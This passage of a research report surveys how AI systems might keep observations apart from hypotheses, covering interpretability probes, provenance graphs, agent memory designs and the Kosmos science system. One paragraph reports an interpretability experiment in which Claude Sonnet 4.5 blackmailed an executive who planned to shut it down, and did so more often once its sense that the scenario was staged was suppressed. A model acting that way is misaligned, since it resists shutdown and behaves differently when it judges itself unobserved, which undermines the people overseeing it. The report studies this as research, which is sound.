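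The alternative is to multiply instead of adding. A *product code* has a separate slot for every combination of claim and kind:

| Case | A and observed | A and guessed | B and observed | B and guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System observed A and guessed B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| System observed B and guessed A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A full product code distinguishes the two cases, but it needs more directions than separate features do. For 1,000 claims and three kinds, it needs 3,000 directions, while separate features need 1,003. If the code must also show which of 50 films a claim came from, the product code needs 150,000 and separate features need 1,053. In a product code, tracing a claim to its film therefore takes far more directions than identifying its kind.

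### Hypotheses held as probabilities

Small networks trained only to predict hold hypotheses in an orderly form. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, generated sequences of symbols with hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a visible symbol at each step. One of these models, Mess3, has three hidden states. Predicting its next symbol as well as possible requires the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. These three probabilities sum to 1, so they correspond to a point in a triangle, and each new symbol moves the point. For Mess3, the points that can occur form a fractal.

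The transformer received only the symbols, yet a linear projection of its final activations closely reproduced the fractal. The hidden states were hypotheses in the strict sense because the network never received them, and weighted sums of its activations were enough to read each one's probability.

In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues later examined how a network holds several such beliefs at once. They ran five independent processes in parallel and merged their outputs into a single symbol, one of 432, so nothing in the data marked the five parts. Each process had three hidden dimensions. A product code for all five would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs with two free numbers each need only 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations, while the product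 code would have needed 135. The five beliefs lay at nearly right angles to one another, and larger networks with room for the full product code gave similar results.

This helps with reading beliefs out, because directions that hardly overlap cause little error. It helps less with binding, because training produced a compact additive code, which loses the connections between the parts unless they are independent given what the network has seen.

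Doubt about a source creates such connections. Suppose a chest X-ray shows pneumonia and an enlarged heart, but there is a 50% chance that the archive swapped it with another patient's. For simplicity, assume the patient has both conditions if the X-ray is his and neither if it isn't. Each condition then has a probability of 0.5, and so does having both. A network that stored only the two separate probabilities would get 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for both. If an ultrasound scan then confirmed the enlarged heart, the probability of pneumonia should rise to 1, but this network would leave it at 0.5.

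Shai and colleagues tested an abstract version of this case. They replaced some symbols with random ones without marking the replacements, so doubt about whether a symbol was genuine linked the beliefs about all five processes. At every noise level, the networks first settled on about ten dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. They added more later in training only when there was more noise. So early in training, the networks had discarded the information that links claims from one doubtful source. If large models have the same tendency, probes might recover each claim accurately without revealing which claims depend on one another.

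Separate beliefs can survive even when the processes influence each other. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer trained to predict two simulated agents that took turns responding to each other's outputs. A linear probe recovered the correct belief about each agent almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with one from a different sequence, leaving the belief about the other agent unchanged. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's predictions and those a Bayesian reasoner would make from the altered beliefs. The network was therefore using these beliefs, and the researchers could change one at a time. Some other processes were harder to steer this way.

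Ehrlich and colleagues also found that an incomplete record can entangle beliefs. In one set of processes, a network that saw both agents' outputs needed 8 dimensions in theory. When the team hid one agent's outputs, beliefs about the two agents were no longer separable, and the requirement rose to about 22. The trained networks used more dimensions than the theory required, but their average also rose, from 16 to 27. In a hospital, doctors order tests partly because of earlier results. If the notes contain the results but not the orders, each new result is evidence about both the patient's illness and the doctor's unrecorded choices. A full record of inputs may therefore make a network easier to read, even for someone with no interest in typed storage.

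It is unclear how far these results extend to large language models. The networks were small, and the researchers knew the correct beliefs because they had built the processes. Nobody knows the correct beliefs for a commercial model, and Ehrlich and colleagues call working without that knowledge the pivotal next step. The separation they found is also between subjects, such as one agent and the other, not between what a network received and what it inferred.

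### Several hypotheses in one thought

A single vector can also hold rival hypotheses. Language models usually reason by writing words, and each written step tends to commit them to one line of thought. In a *continuous chain of thought*, the model feeds a vector back into itself instead of a written word. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) analyses this method on a search problem: finding which points in a network of one-way links can be reached from a starting point. According to the theory, the vector after a given number of steps is a mixture of all the points that can be reached from the start within that many links.

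Trained models matched the prediction. The researchers compared each thought vector with the vector for every point, and points within range were much more similar to it than distant ones. Among the points within range, those at the edge of the search, where the next step would start, were the most similar. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) proposes a theory of why training produces such mixtures. In a simplified two-layer transformer, a measure of how strongly the model searches locally stays bounded during training, so the model can follow promising links without dropping the alternatives too early.

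This is attractive for a differential diagnosis, since pneumonia, a collapsed lung and fluid could all remain under consideration until the evidence distinguishes them. De Kleer wanted his truth maintenance system to keep alternatives open in the same way, and it had to store explicit sets of assumptions to do so.

An idealised mixture, however, records which points the search reached but not how it reached them. Suppose the start links to B and C, B links to D, and C links to E. After two steps the mixture contains B, C, D and E. If B linked to E and C to D instead, it would contain the same four points. A model that wrote out its reasoning would have to write "B, therefore D", which a reader could compare with the links. A reader with only the vector would have to redo the search from the input.

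### Reading unspoken words in Claude

Anthropic's study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) is part of the evidence from full-sized commercial models. It looked for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does so, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's own models. The title refers to a theory of the human brain in which a small selection of information becomes available to many specialised processes at once.

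Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, starts from cause and effect. For each layer, the team calculates how a small change in the activations would change the network's final list of numbers, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging over a thousand prompts removes what is peculiar to any one of them and leaves a single matrix J for the layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and apply the network's own output step, the matrix W:

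word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here "norm" rescales the list and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The top-scoring words are the ones the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Each word has its own direction, and the team calls the set of vectors that can be built from a few of these directions the *J-space*. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations.

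Much of the model's multi-step reasoning passes through this small part. For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. The model had inferred "spider" without writing it down, and its answer depended on that inference. Across 50 such prompts, replacements like this produced the matching new answer in 70% of cases. When the team gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers, so a reader could follow the calculation.

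Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether other encodings of the same concepts would work as well. They built probes for the unspoken steps without using the lens, then split each probe into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance but redirected the answer 61% of the time. The remainder redirected it 28% of the time, and only 6% when the team stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space. The model's reasoning therefore relies mainly on the part inside the J-space, which a probe's accuracy alone could not have shown.

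One of their experiments bears on where observation ends and interpretation begins. The team replaced a country name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. To see the evidence before the model settles on an interpretation, a reader would therefore have to look in the early layers. But the lens produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, so it becomes readable at about the point where the ambiguity disappears.

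The lens can also fail to show what routine judgements are based on. When the model read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task was. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answers to questions about the language and about famous authors who wrote in it, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the J-space also had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. If a model classifies X-rays in a similarly routine way, the words in the lens may have little to do with its diagnosis.

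### What the lens shows about source

Some of the words in the lens resemble source labels. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received invented search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model processed the results, and the model left the results out of its answer. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while instructed to concentrate on citrus fruit. The lens showed "orange" together with "imagine" and "thoughts".

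Such labels can affect behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in a test scenario where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. When they removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, the model remarked that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model had therefore acted on a distinction between real and staged situations. But "fake" is a conclusion about a document's reliability, and a model can reach it without recording where the document came from.

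A test with word lists is more discouraging. After the model had read only the word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When all 80 words of a list belonged to one category, nearly the whole list appeared in the lens after the model had read the first few. This is a plain failure to separate observation from hypothesis, because the same readout contained both words the model had received and words it merely associated with them.

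Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that binding is unsolved: if "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear together, the lens does not show how they are connected. A radiologist who saw "opacity", "fluid" and "imagine" would likewise not know how they were related. The team also says it has not identified what causes a concept to enter the J-space, so a reader can test the effects of "spider" but cannot trace its cause.

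The number of words in the lens doesn't indicate the number of claims either. About 25 word directions are typically active at once. In a commentary invited by Anthropic, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) suggest that several of these words may describe facets of one object or scene. They read the later list experiments as showing only one or two coherent ideas per layer. An auditor who sees 25 words may therefore be looking at only one or two claims, and the lens does not group the words.

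### Clean or entangled

How well any readout can work depends on how tidily training arranges a network, and researchers disagree about how tidy that arrangement is. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues, as Henry reports it, that a neuron usually starts with one core job and extends it during training. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" comes to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". If so, much of what looks like several unrelated concepts in one neuron is a single job that has grown. By his preliminary count, about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, have one main job. He presents the idea as an informal working hypothesis, and the figure depends on the threshold he chose.

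*Questioning representational optimism in deep learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) offers the opposite hypothesis, that ordinary training often leaves representations fractured, with one concept split into disconnected pieces, and entangled, with unrelated concepts mixed together. Either problem would make a probe for sources less reliable. If "guessed" had one direction in medical text and another in legal text, a probe trained on medical text would fail on contracts. If "guessed" shared a direction with "rare disease", the probe would mark well-documented rare diagnoses as guesses.

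The nearly separate beliefs in the experiments by Shai and colleagues support the optimists. That team thinks larger models face even stronger pressure to divide the world into parts, because they have much more to fit in. But their networks had four layers, and Cammarata's count is preliminary, so both are weak grounds for relying on a probe in a clinic. Even clean features would not settle the matter, since the sum A + B + observed + guessed has four clean features but doesn't show which of A and B was observed.

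### From concepts to attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers identify an AI system's *propositional attitudes* as well as its concepts. These attitudes are its beliefs, desires, suspicions and other stances towards complete statements. Someone can hold two attitudes to one statement, for example by believing that it is raining and wishing that it weren't. Finding the concept "pneumonia" active in a network therefore does not show whether the system believes that the patient has it, suspects it or is about to rule it out.

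His central project is *thought logging*. A second system would take the facts about an AI system's computation and list its attitudes over time. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* gives a sample log from a chess game, with the goal of winning, a judgement at 0.8 credence that a certain queen move would win, the goal of making that move, and the move. A log for the X-ray system might read:

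- Believes (0.95): the film shows an opacity.
- Suspects (0.7): the patient has pneumonia.
- Judges: treatment would do more good than harm.

Each line ties an attitude to a whole statement, which the Jacobian lens cannot do. But the attitude doesn't show where the statement came from, because an observation and a confident guess are both beliefs. The models that Asadi and colleagues tested confidently described images they had never received, and a log of such a model could contain the same first line, with the same 0.95.

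Two extensions would help with this. *Reason logging* adds the system's reasons for each attitude, so the first line could continue "because of Thursday's film". *Mechanism logging* adds the internal mechanisms that produced each attitude. Chalmers expects reasons to be more useful to ordinary readers and mechanisms to scientists. Checking whether an explanation is faithful would take both, because the reason log might list the film while the mechanism log showed that the belief came from the referral note.

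Building a log first requires knowing what makes an internal state mean "there is an opacity". The Decoder describes two principles that Chalmers draws on. On the information principle, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, which is close to what a probe tests. On the use principle, a state represents an opacity if it makes the system respond as though there were one, which is close to what an intervention tests. The two principles lead to different conclusions when a system describes a missing image, because the state has every effect an observation would have but corresponds to no film.

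Chalmers concedes that a complete log is impossible, since a system could hold infinitely many attitudes. A system that believes there is exactly one opacity arguably also believes that there are fewer than two, fewer than three, and so on. He would settle for logging only the attitudes that are currently active or especially important.

Chalmers also finds that current methods supply only parts of a thought log. Causal tracing, which alters parts of a network to find where it stores a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is fragile and depends on how the prompt is worded. Some newer probes can combine "Greg" and "Italy" into the statement that Greg lives in Italy, but they are hard to generalise. Both methods mainly capture belief-like attitudes, so they might detect "the patient has pneumonia" but miss the goal of treating it. Researchers can inspect every activation, an advantage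 over anyone studying a human mind, but Chalmers still calls thought logging a highly nontrivial research programme.

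## The case for keeping the record outside the model

A hospital can check a radiologist's report without knowing how she reached her conclusions, because the report names a film that is kept in the archive. Advocates of an outside record want to check AI systems the same way. They accept that observation, hypothesis and judgement stay mixed in the model's activations, but they require ordinary software to link every claim the system releases to stored evidence that others can examine.

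In truth maintenance and in Scientist AI, the reasoning runs on labelled statements. With an outside record, the model can reason in any way, and other software checks its output. A hospital could therefore use a commercial model whose activations it cannot read, and could replace the model while keeping the record. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, design such a system for AI agents with long-term memory. They point out that a statement does not become part of the agent's history just because a model can generate it, and that a new model working from the same store inherits the same accepted claims.

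Storage space is another reason to keep the record outside the model. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) states as a theorem that if the permitted questions can tell N histories apart, an exact summary needs at least log₂ N bits. For example, the merged belief Beta(8, 4) can come from 32 combinations of prior and data, so recording which one produced it takes another log₂ 32 = 5 bits. A model with a fixed number of weights cannot hold an unlimited history exactly, but an outside store can grow with every film.

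### A provenance graph for the X-ray case

A *provenance graph* is a set of stored items joined by arrows, each running from an item to something that depends on it. The arrows never form a loop, so following them backwards always leads to *roots*, items that depend on nothing else in the graph.

The X-ray system starts with its sources. When Thursday's film arrives, the software stores it with the scanner's identity, the time and a digital fingerprint of the file. It stores the referral note with its sender and the channel it came through. The hospital's values for the benefit and harm of treatment are a third source. As the model produces claims, the software adds each one, draws arrows from whatever the claim rests on, and notes which software version and settings produced it. If the 0.7 for pneumonia rests on both the film and the note, the graph looks like this:

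| Item | Depends directly on | Roots |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday's film | Nothing | The film |
| Referral note (fever and cough) | Nothing | The note |
| Values for benefit and harm | Nothing | The values |
| Opacity in the right lower lobe | The film | The film |
| Pneumonia, 0.7 | The opacity and the note | The film and the note |
| Treat | Pneumonia, 0.7, and the values | The film, the note and the values |

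A reviewer who doubts "treat" can now go back one step at a time until she reaches the item she disagrees with.

Suppose the archive then reports that the film belongs to another patient. The software adds a notice of withdrawal and works out again which claims still have support. Under He and Yu's rule, a claim keeps its support if at least one complete set of the items it rests on, traced back to the roots, contains nothing withdrawn. The opacity, the 0.7 and the advice all need the film, so they lose their support. A "pneumonia" entry based on a positive culture would keep its support, as it did in de Kleer's program. The old entries stay in the store, so an investigator can still reconstruct what information the system had on Thursday.

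The graph records support as either present or absent, as in truth maintenance, so it can mark 0.7 as unsupported but does not contain the probability that should replace it. To get that probability, the system has to read the case again without the film.

### Guesses stay guesses

He and Yu give every item one of nine roles, in three groups. Observed events and attributed reports are grounded. Calculations, interpretations and recorded beliefs are derived from other items. Hypotheses, unverified search results, probabilistic interpretations and *model priors* (whatever the model produces from its training) are unverified. The rules cover statements an agent makes about itself, its user or the people it deals with, but they work just as well for statements about a patient.

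An item never changes its role. The software can only create a new item, in a new role, that points back to the old one. He and Yu call this *promotion*. A model prior may become a hypothesis, but nothing that depends directly on an unverified item may become an observed event or an attributed report. The model may go from "fever and cough often mean pneumonia" to "this patient may have pneumonia", but it cannot turn the second statement into a finding by rereading or summarising it, however often it does so.

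New observations enter only as roots, and only after checks on the device, the capture path, the file and the timestamp. A doctor's message needs a check on its sender and channel. It then counts only as a report of what the doctor wrote, like a communication act in Scientist AI. An opacity that a vision model detects on a film would presumably count as a probabilistic interpretation.

The ban protects only the two grounded roles. Each operator writes its own policy on whether a hypothesis may become a recorded belief, such as a diagnosis in the patient's problem list. A reviewer who finds "pneumonia" among the recorded beliefs needs to read that policy to know how much the entry means.

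Under a further rule, two claims count as independent, and so can corroborate each other, only if each has at least one recognised root and they share none. A radiologist's letter about the film and a discharge summary that quotes the letter both have the film as their root, so they do not corroborate each other. The rule prevents the double counting that raised a probability from 0.80 to 0.98 in the earlier example. A positive culture has its own root, so it does corroborate the letter.

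This rule sometimes understates independence and sometimes overstates it. It does not count a claim based on the film and a culture as independent of a claim based on the film and a blood test, because they share the film as a root, even though the culture and the blood test are separate evidence. Alpay and Alpay also warn that items with different roots can still be correlated, and that a missing link can hide a dependence, as in the earlier case of the radiologist who already knew about the fever. The rule reliably catches copying if someone recorded it, but it misses common causes, such as a badly calibrated scanner that may put the same false patch on two films.

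### Checking claims before release

The graph helps only if something compares the model's answers with it. He and Yu put a *mediator* between the model and the user. The mediator splits a draft answer into claims and looks each one up in the graph. Each claim is marked as supported, unknown or unavailable, with a warning if the evidence conflicts, is out of date or is closed to this user. The mediator releases claims that match a supported, current entry and blocks or qualifies the rest. A revised draft goes through the same check.

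"Unknown" means only that the store holds no supporting evidence that this user is allowed to see. The system may tell a doctor that it has no record of pneumonia, but not that the patient doesn't have pneumonia. If an operator decides that users should not learn whether a confidential record exists, the system gives the same reply for "unknown" and "withheld". This protects patients, but a reviewer without access can't tell whether evidence is missing or hidden, so only people with access can verify the claim.

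He and Yu tested their typed rules on 24 cases that they wrote by hand. In 19 of them, releasing the draft claim without qualification would be unsafe, for example because a permission has expired, a chain of three summaries has a single source, or a simulation log is presented as a real observation. The other five contain properly supported claims. A rule that treated everything stored as fit to release let through all 19 unsafe claims, and one that relied on source tags let through 18. The typed rules blocked 17 and turned the other two into statements that the sources disagree. All three approaches released the five supported claims.

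This shows that the program follows its own rules. It is weak evidence of how the design would perform in use, because He and Yu did not test a language model or a search system end to end. The test cases are structured claims with their roots already filled in, and the published code does not traverse a full graph, check where new items came from or extract claims from prose. Extraction may be the hardest part. "His pneumonia has improved since Thursday" asserts an improvement and presupposes the pneumonia, and He and Yu concede that such presuppositions can go undetected. The comparison also favours their design, because a rule that ignores dates was bound to release an expired permission. He and Yu name three results that would count against the design: extraction that misses too many claims, a check that blocks too many valid answers, and a simpler rule that does equally well.

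Alpay and Alpay ran a small test of whether showing a model source labels is enough or whether software has to enforce them. They invented 32 cases with yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone had authorised a registration. They asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small open model, each question twice, once with the answer options in each order. In some prompts they added one or five copies of a summary that contradicted the original record. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 64.

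| What the model read | No false summary | One copy | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records without source fields | 37 | 36 | 28 |
| Records with source labels | 45 | 34 | 32 |
| Labelled records, with all summaries removed first | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Guessing would score about 32. The labels helped as long as nothing contradicted the record, but a single false summary removed the benefit. The last row had to be constant because the prompts were identical once the software had removed the summaries. The model was also erratic. Even with labels and no false summary, reversing the order of the answer options changed its answer in 19 of the 32 cases. A larger model might attend more to labels, so the test shows only that labels in a prompt can fail. It still gives some support for enforcing the separation in software.

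### Agent memories that keep evidence apart

Agents that work with someone for months need a memory, and several recent designs store evidence apart from what the system inferred from it. Hindsight, a system from 2025, has four stores, which *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) lists as world facts, experiences, observations and opinions. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes them as facts, experiences, entity summaries and beliefs, so Hindsight's "observations" are not raw inputs. It also reports that Hindsight links facts to their sources but keeps no history of its beliefs, because each new version replaces the old one. Hindsight is a competitor to Zhu and Wu's system, so this criticism needs some caution.

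Joshi's own system, Eywa, stores each message unchanged before any model interprets it. A language model then proposes facts, and software accepts a fact only if its wording overlaps with the message, its subject appears there, exact values such as dates match, and it keeps any "not" or "maybe" from the original. In one audit, these checks rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts. Every fact accepted this way links to its message. Joshi claims only that the link proves the user wrote the sentence, even if the user was being sarcastic.

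Agent Zero Memory keeps a timeline of events, a graph of people and projects, and a set of curated documents. Each item has a label for its origin, which distinguishes, for example, the system's inferences from content taken from a document or conversation. A *citation lock* lets the model cite only items that it opened while answering. Zhu and Wu write that this structurally excludes fabrication. Their definition also requires the cited items to support every claim, but the interface can enforce only that the model opened them, so the model can still misstate a document it cites.

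*CivicBench* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a ledger for public data instead of conversations. Its 400 tasks cover the records of four American cities. One task is to find the districts where complaints about water and sewers rose most. A complaint count is an observation of what residents reported, but the claim that the pipes are worse is a hypothesis. The benchmark penalises a system that states this hypothesis as a result. The ledger records each tool result as an entry with its file, field, place, period, parent entries and status. A failed tool call cannot support a claim. If two equally strong entries contradict each other, the ledger keeps both and marks the conflict.

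The results for the three conversational systems come from the same two benchmarks. LoCoMo has 1,540 questions about ten very long conversations, not counting its trick questions, and LongMemEval has 500 questions about many separate chats.

| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 89.6% | 91.4% |
| Eywa | 90.2% | 88.2% |
| Agent Zero Memory | 93.6% | 95.6% |

These figures are not directly comparable, because the teams used different models and different judges, and Eywa's LongMemEval figure measures whether the retrieved text was sufficient. The comparison with Mastra is more telling. Its memory is a running log that a model rewrites when it gets too long, and according to Zhu and Wu, the entries that survive can't be traced back to their sources. Mastra still scored 94.9% on LongMemEval, less than a point below Agent Zero Memory, so a system can evidently answer these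 questions very well without being able to show where its answers came from.

Wu and colleagues tested nine models on CivicBench, comparing the ledger with a plain transcript of everything the model had done. The ledger raised the mean score by 0.02 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for eight of the nine models the gain was larger than chance would easily explain. The exception, GPT-5.6-terra, scored highest with either memory, at 0.54 with the transcript and 0.56 with the ledger. Stronger models may need less help keeping track of evidence, but one model is weak support for that.

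None of these studies isolates the effect of separating evidence from inference. When Zhu and Wu restricted the search methods, scores fell by 1.2 to 1.8 points, but they left testing the removal of individual stores for later work. Joshi did not test a version of Eywa without the separation, but he had Qwen3 32B answer from memories written by different models. It scored 69% with its own memories and 80% with those written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the quality of the memories matters a great deal within a single architecture.

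Wu and colleagues tested their ledger by removing one stage at a time. The score fell by 0.002 without the stage that reconciles entries, by 0.012 without the checks against the task's requirements, and by 0.128, from 0.362 to 0.234, without the stage that selects entries and shows them to the model. Most of the measured benefit therefore depends on showing the model the right entries. The decisive comparison would give a model the same evidence with and without types. Wu and colleagues also tested a memory of raw tool results with the same space limit, but they compared it with the ledger only on how much of the required evidence reached the model (84% for the raw results and 90% for the ledger, using DeepSeek V4 Flash). Alpay and Alpay ran a small test in which the content was the same with and without labels. Adding labels produced eight more correct answers, two fewer or four more, depending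 on the number of false summaries.

The better argument for these memories is that people can find out what went wrong, which a single score would not show. Joshi sorted Eywa's 59 remaining errors on LongMemEval by stage. In 27 the search missed a stored fact, in 12 the fact dropped out before the model saw it, in another 12 the system had never extracted it, and in seven the answer needed several memories put together. The model had the evidence and didn't use it in only one case.

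However, good tracing does not ensure good answers. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash, all 1,432 ledger entries that Wu and colleagues checked led back to a successful tool result, yet the mean task score was 0.35. The same check found three entries, labelled as observed, that recorded a file as read when the agent had only seen its name in a catalogue. The check caught them because the tool log was separate from the labels.

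### Kosmos and the accuracy of judgements

The most ambitious use of linked claims so far is in automated science. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name from the company Edison Scientific, which takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, the system gives up to ten tasks to agents that analyse data or search the literature. It adds summaries of their results to a shared store, called a world model, and uses it to choose the next tasks. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or a notebook file containing the code and its output.

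To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and sorted them by origin. Expert scientists tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or looked for it in the literature, then marked it as supported or refuted.

| Origin of the statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% |
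| All statements | 79.4% |

The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so the grades measure whether the statements are true, not whether the cited notebook or paper supports them. The groups are also small. The percentages fit 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19, and with only 19 interpretations, the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The drop from roughly 84% for the other statements is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

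In this report's terms, the statements about data are close to observations, and the interpretations are hypotheses and judgements. Kosmos cites sources for both. A scientist can check a number by running the notebook again, but to check an interpretation she has to decide whether the notebook and the paper together justify it, a step that neither document contains.

The averages don't show how much of the loss happens at that step. Suppose an interpretation combines one finding from data with one from the literature, and is wrong whenever either is. If errors in the two are independent, both are right with probability 0.855 × 0.821 = 0.70. An inference that is sound 82% of the time would then lower the interpretation's accuracy to 58%. So interpretations could be much less accurate than the findings they combine even if Kosmos reasons about as reliably as it reads the literature. Finding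 out how much of the loss comes from the inference requires links from each interpretation to its particular premises, and a grade for each premise and for the inference.

One of the seven discoveries in the report is an example of such an inference. Kosmos analysed measurements of chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and found that certain building blocks of DNA and RNA had decreased while the products made from them had increased. It proposed that the brain was recycling these materials to save energy. Its measured changes for the top 15 chemicals agreed almost perfectly with an unpublished human analysis (R² = 0.998). Kosmos also looked for correlations that would suggest the brain was making the products from scratch, found no strong ones, and ruled that explanation out. But the dataset contained only the amounts present at one moment, and Mitchener and colleagues note that settling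 the question would take measurements over time. Every link from this conclusion to its notebook can be correct, but a provenance graph doesn't show that the experiment needed to settle the question was never run.

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) independently tested Kosmos on three hypotheses in radiation biology, checking whether each predicted outcomes better than randomly chosen genes would. In breast cancer cells, the activity of the gene CDO1 before irradiation clearly predicted the strength of the response better than random genes did. A 12-gene signature for the return of prostate cancer after radiotherapy had some predictive value, but other sets of genes did about as well, so the paper rated it plausible but uncertain. A cell's capacity to repair DNA predicted the response of p53, a gene that reacts to DNA damage, no better than random genes did. Three hypotheses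 are too few for an accuracy rate, but they illustrate the same difficulty, because a correct correlation can look convincing until someone compares it with the results for random genes.

### Does it matter why the model took the steps?

The main objection to an outside record is that even a complete list of steps doesn't explain why the model took them. The log of the X-ray case may list every item in the right order without showing whether the film affected the advice. The arrows into "pneumonia, 0.7" come from someone's rule about what the claim is based on, or from the model's own account, and either can be wrong.

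In *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish influence from support. A tool result can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. They therefore describe one graph of everything that happened in a run and another of which evidence supports or contradicts which claim. Where the log shows only that content flowed from a document into a claim, the second graph has a "candidate" link, which a reviewer should not read as support. Very different runs can produce the same support graph, so nobody can use it to reconstruct what the model did. None of the benchmarks in their catalogue tests the whole chain from source to final action. They also found few systems that protect their logs against later changes, and an outside record is of little use if someone can edit it after a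 mistake.

Defenders of the outside record reply that a user mostly needs evidence that supports the claim. If the film shows an opacity and the opacity justifies 0.7, the doctor can accept the 0.7 whatever went on inside the model. Likewise, mathematicians accept a proof without asking how its author thought of it. This works well for claims that someone can check in full against stored evidence, but less well for interpretations like those in Kosmos, where the reader has to trust part of the reasoning because checking it would take weeks.

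An outside record can also rule out inputs as causes of an answer, though it cannot identify which input decided it. Alpay and Alpay prove that if an answer depends only on the question, the policy, the admitted records and independent random choices, then changing any excluded record leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. Under those conditions, if the referral note never reached the model, it did not cause the advice. The conditions are demanding, because the excluded text must not have affected which records the search selected, and the model must not have seen it in training. For inputs that did reach the model, a hospital with a full log can rerun the case without the film, much as Asadi and colleagues suggest for image questions. If the advice stays the same, the film was not necessary for it, although it might have been sufficient without the note.

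The objection still largely holds where the evidence permits more than one judgement. Suppose the probability of pneumonia is 0.7, and treating a patient without it does about 2.3 times as much harm as treating a patient with it does good. Treating and waiting are then about equally good. A model could recommend treatment for insured patients and waiting for uninsured ones, and every recommendation would cite a real film, a reasonable probability and the hospital's own values. A mediator that checks one claim at a time would release them all. An auditor could find the pattern by comparing several hundred records, but only if the recorded inputs include insurance status and she thinks to look for it.

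## Whether there is observation free of hypothesis

All three positions assume that a system has observations it can separate from hypotheses and judgements. Truth maintenance starts from premises, Scientist AI starts from measured values, and the provenance graph lists "opacity in the right lower lobe" as based on the film alone. Many philosophers of science would object that this description also depends on what the observer already knew and expected. If expectations shape a description before anyone can record it, even a correctly labelled observation is partly hypothesis.

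### Theory-laden observation and its critics

According to one argument, observation is *theory-laden*, meaning that the theories a person already holds affect what she observes. Brewer and Loschky (2005), in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Influences on Observation*, trace this argument to the philosopher N. R. Hanson in 1958 and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn in 1962. Hanson asked whether Tycho Brahe, who thought that the sun circles the earth, and Johannes Kepler, who thought that the earth circles the sun, see the same thing at dawn. He answered that in an important sense they don't. Kuhn drew on an experiment in which people were shown playing cards, including a few impossible ones such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, most people identified the impossible cards as ordinary ones and noticed nothing odd.

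How much it matters that an observation assumes a theory depends on the theory. Anyone who writes "opacity" has to know that an X-ray film shows how strongly tissue weakens a beam. That does little harm, because doctors who disagree about the diagnosis agree about X-rays. It would be much worse if a radiologist saw a patch because she suspected pneumonia, while her colleague, who suspected a broken rib, saw none, because they could not then use the film to settle their disagreement.

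In *Observation Reconsidered* (1984), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception is mostly protected from the influence of a person's beliefs. He said the most important argument for theory-laden observation rests on the idea that perception is continuous with thinking, and he rejected that idea. He held that perception begins in *modules*, special-purpose mechanisms that have little access to a person's beliefs. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has them reversed. The lines still look unequal to people who have measured them and know they are equal.

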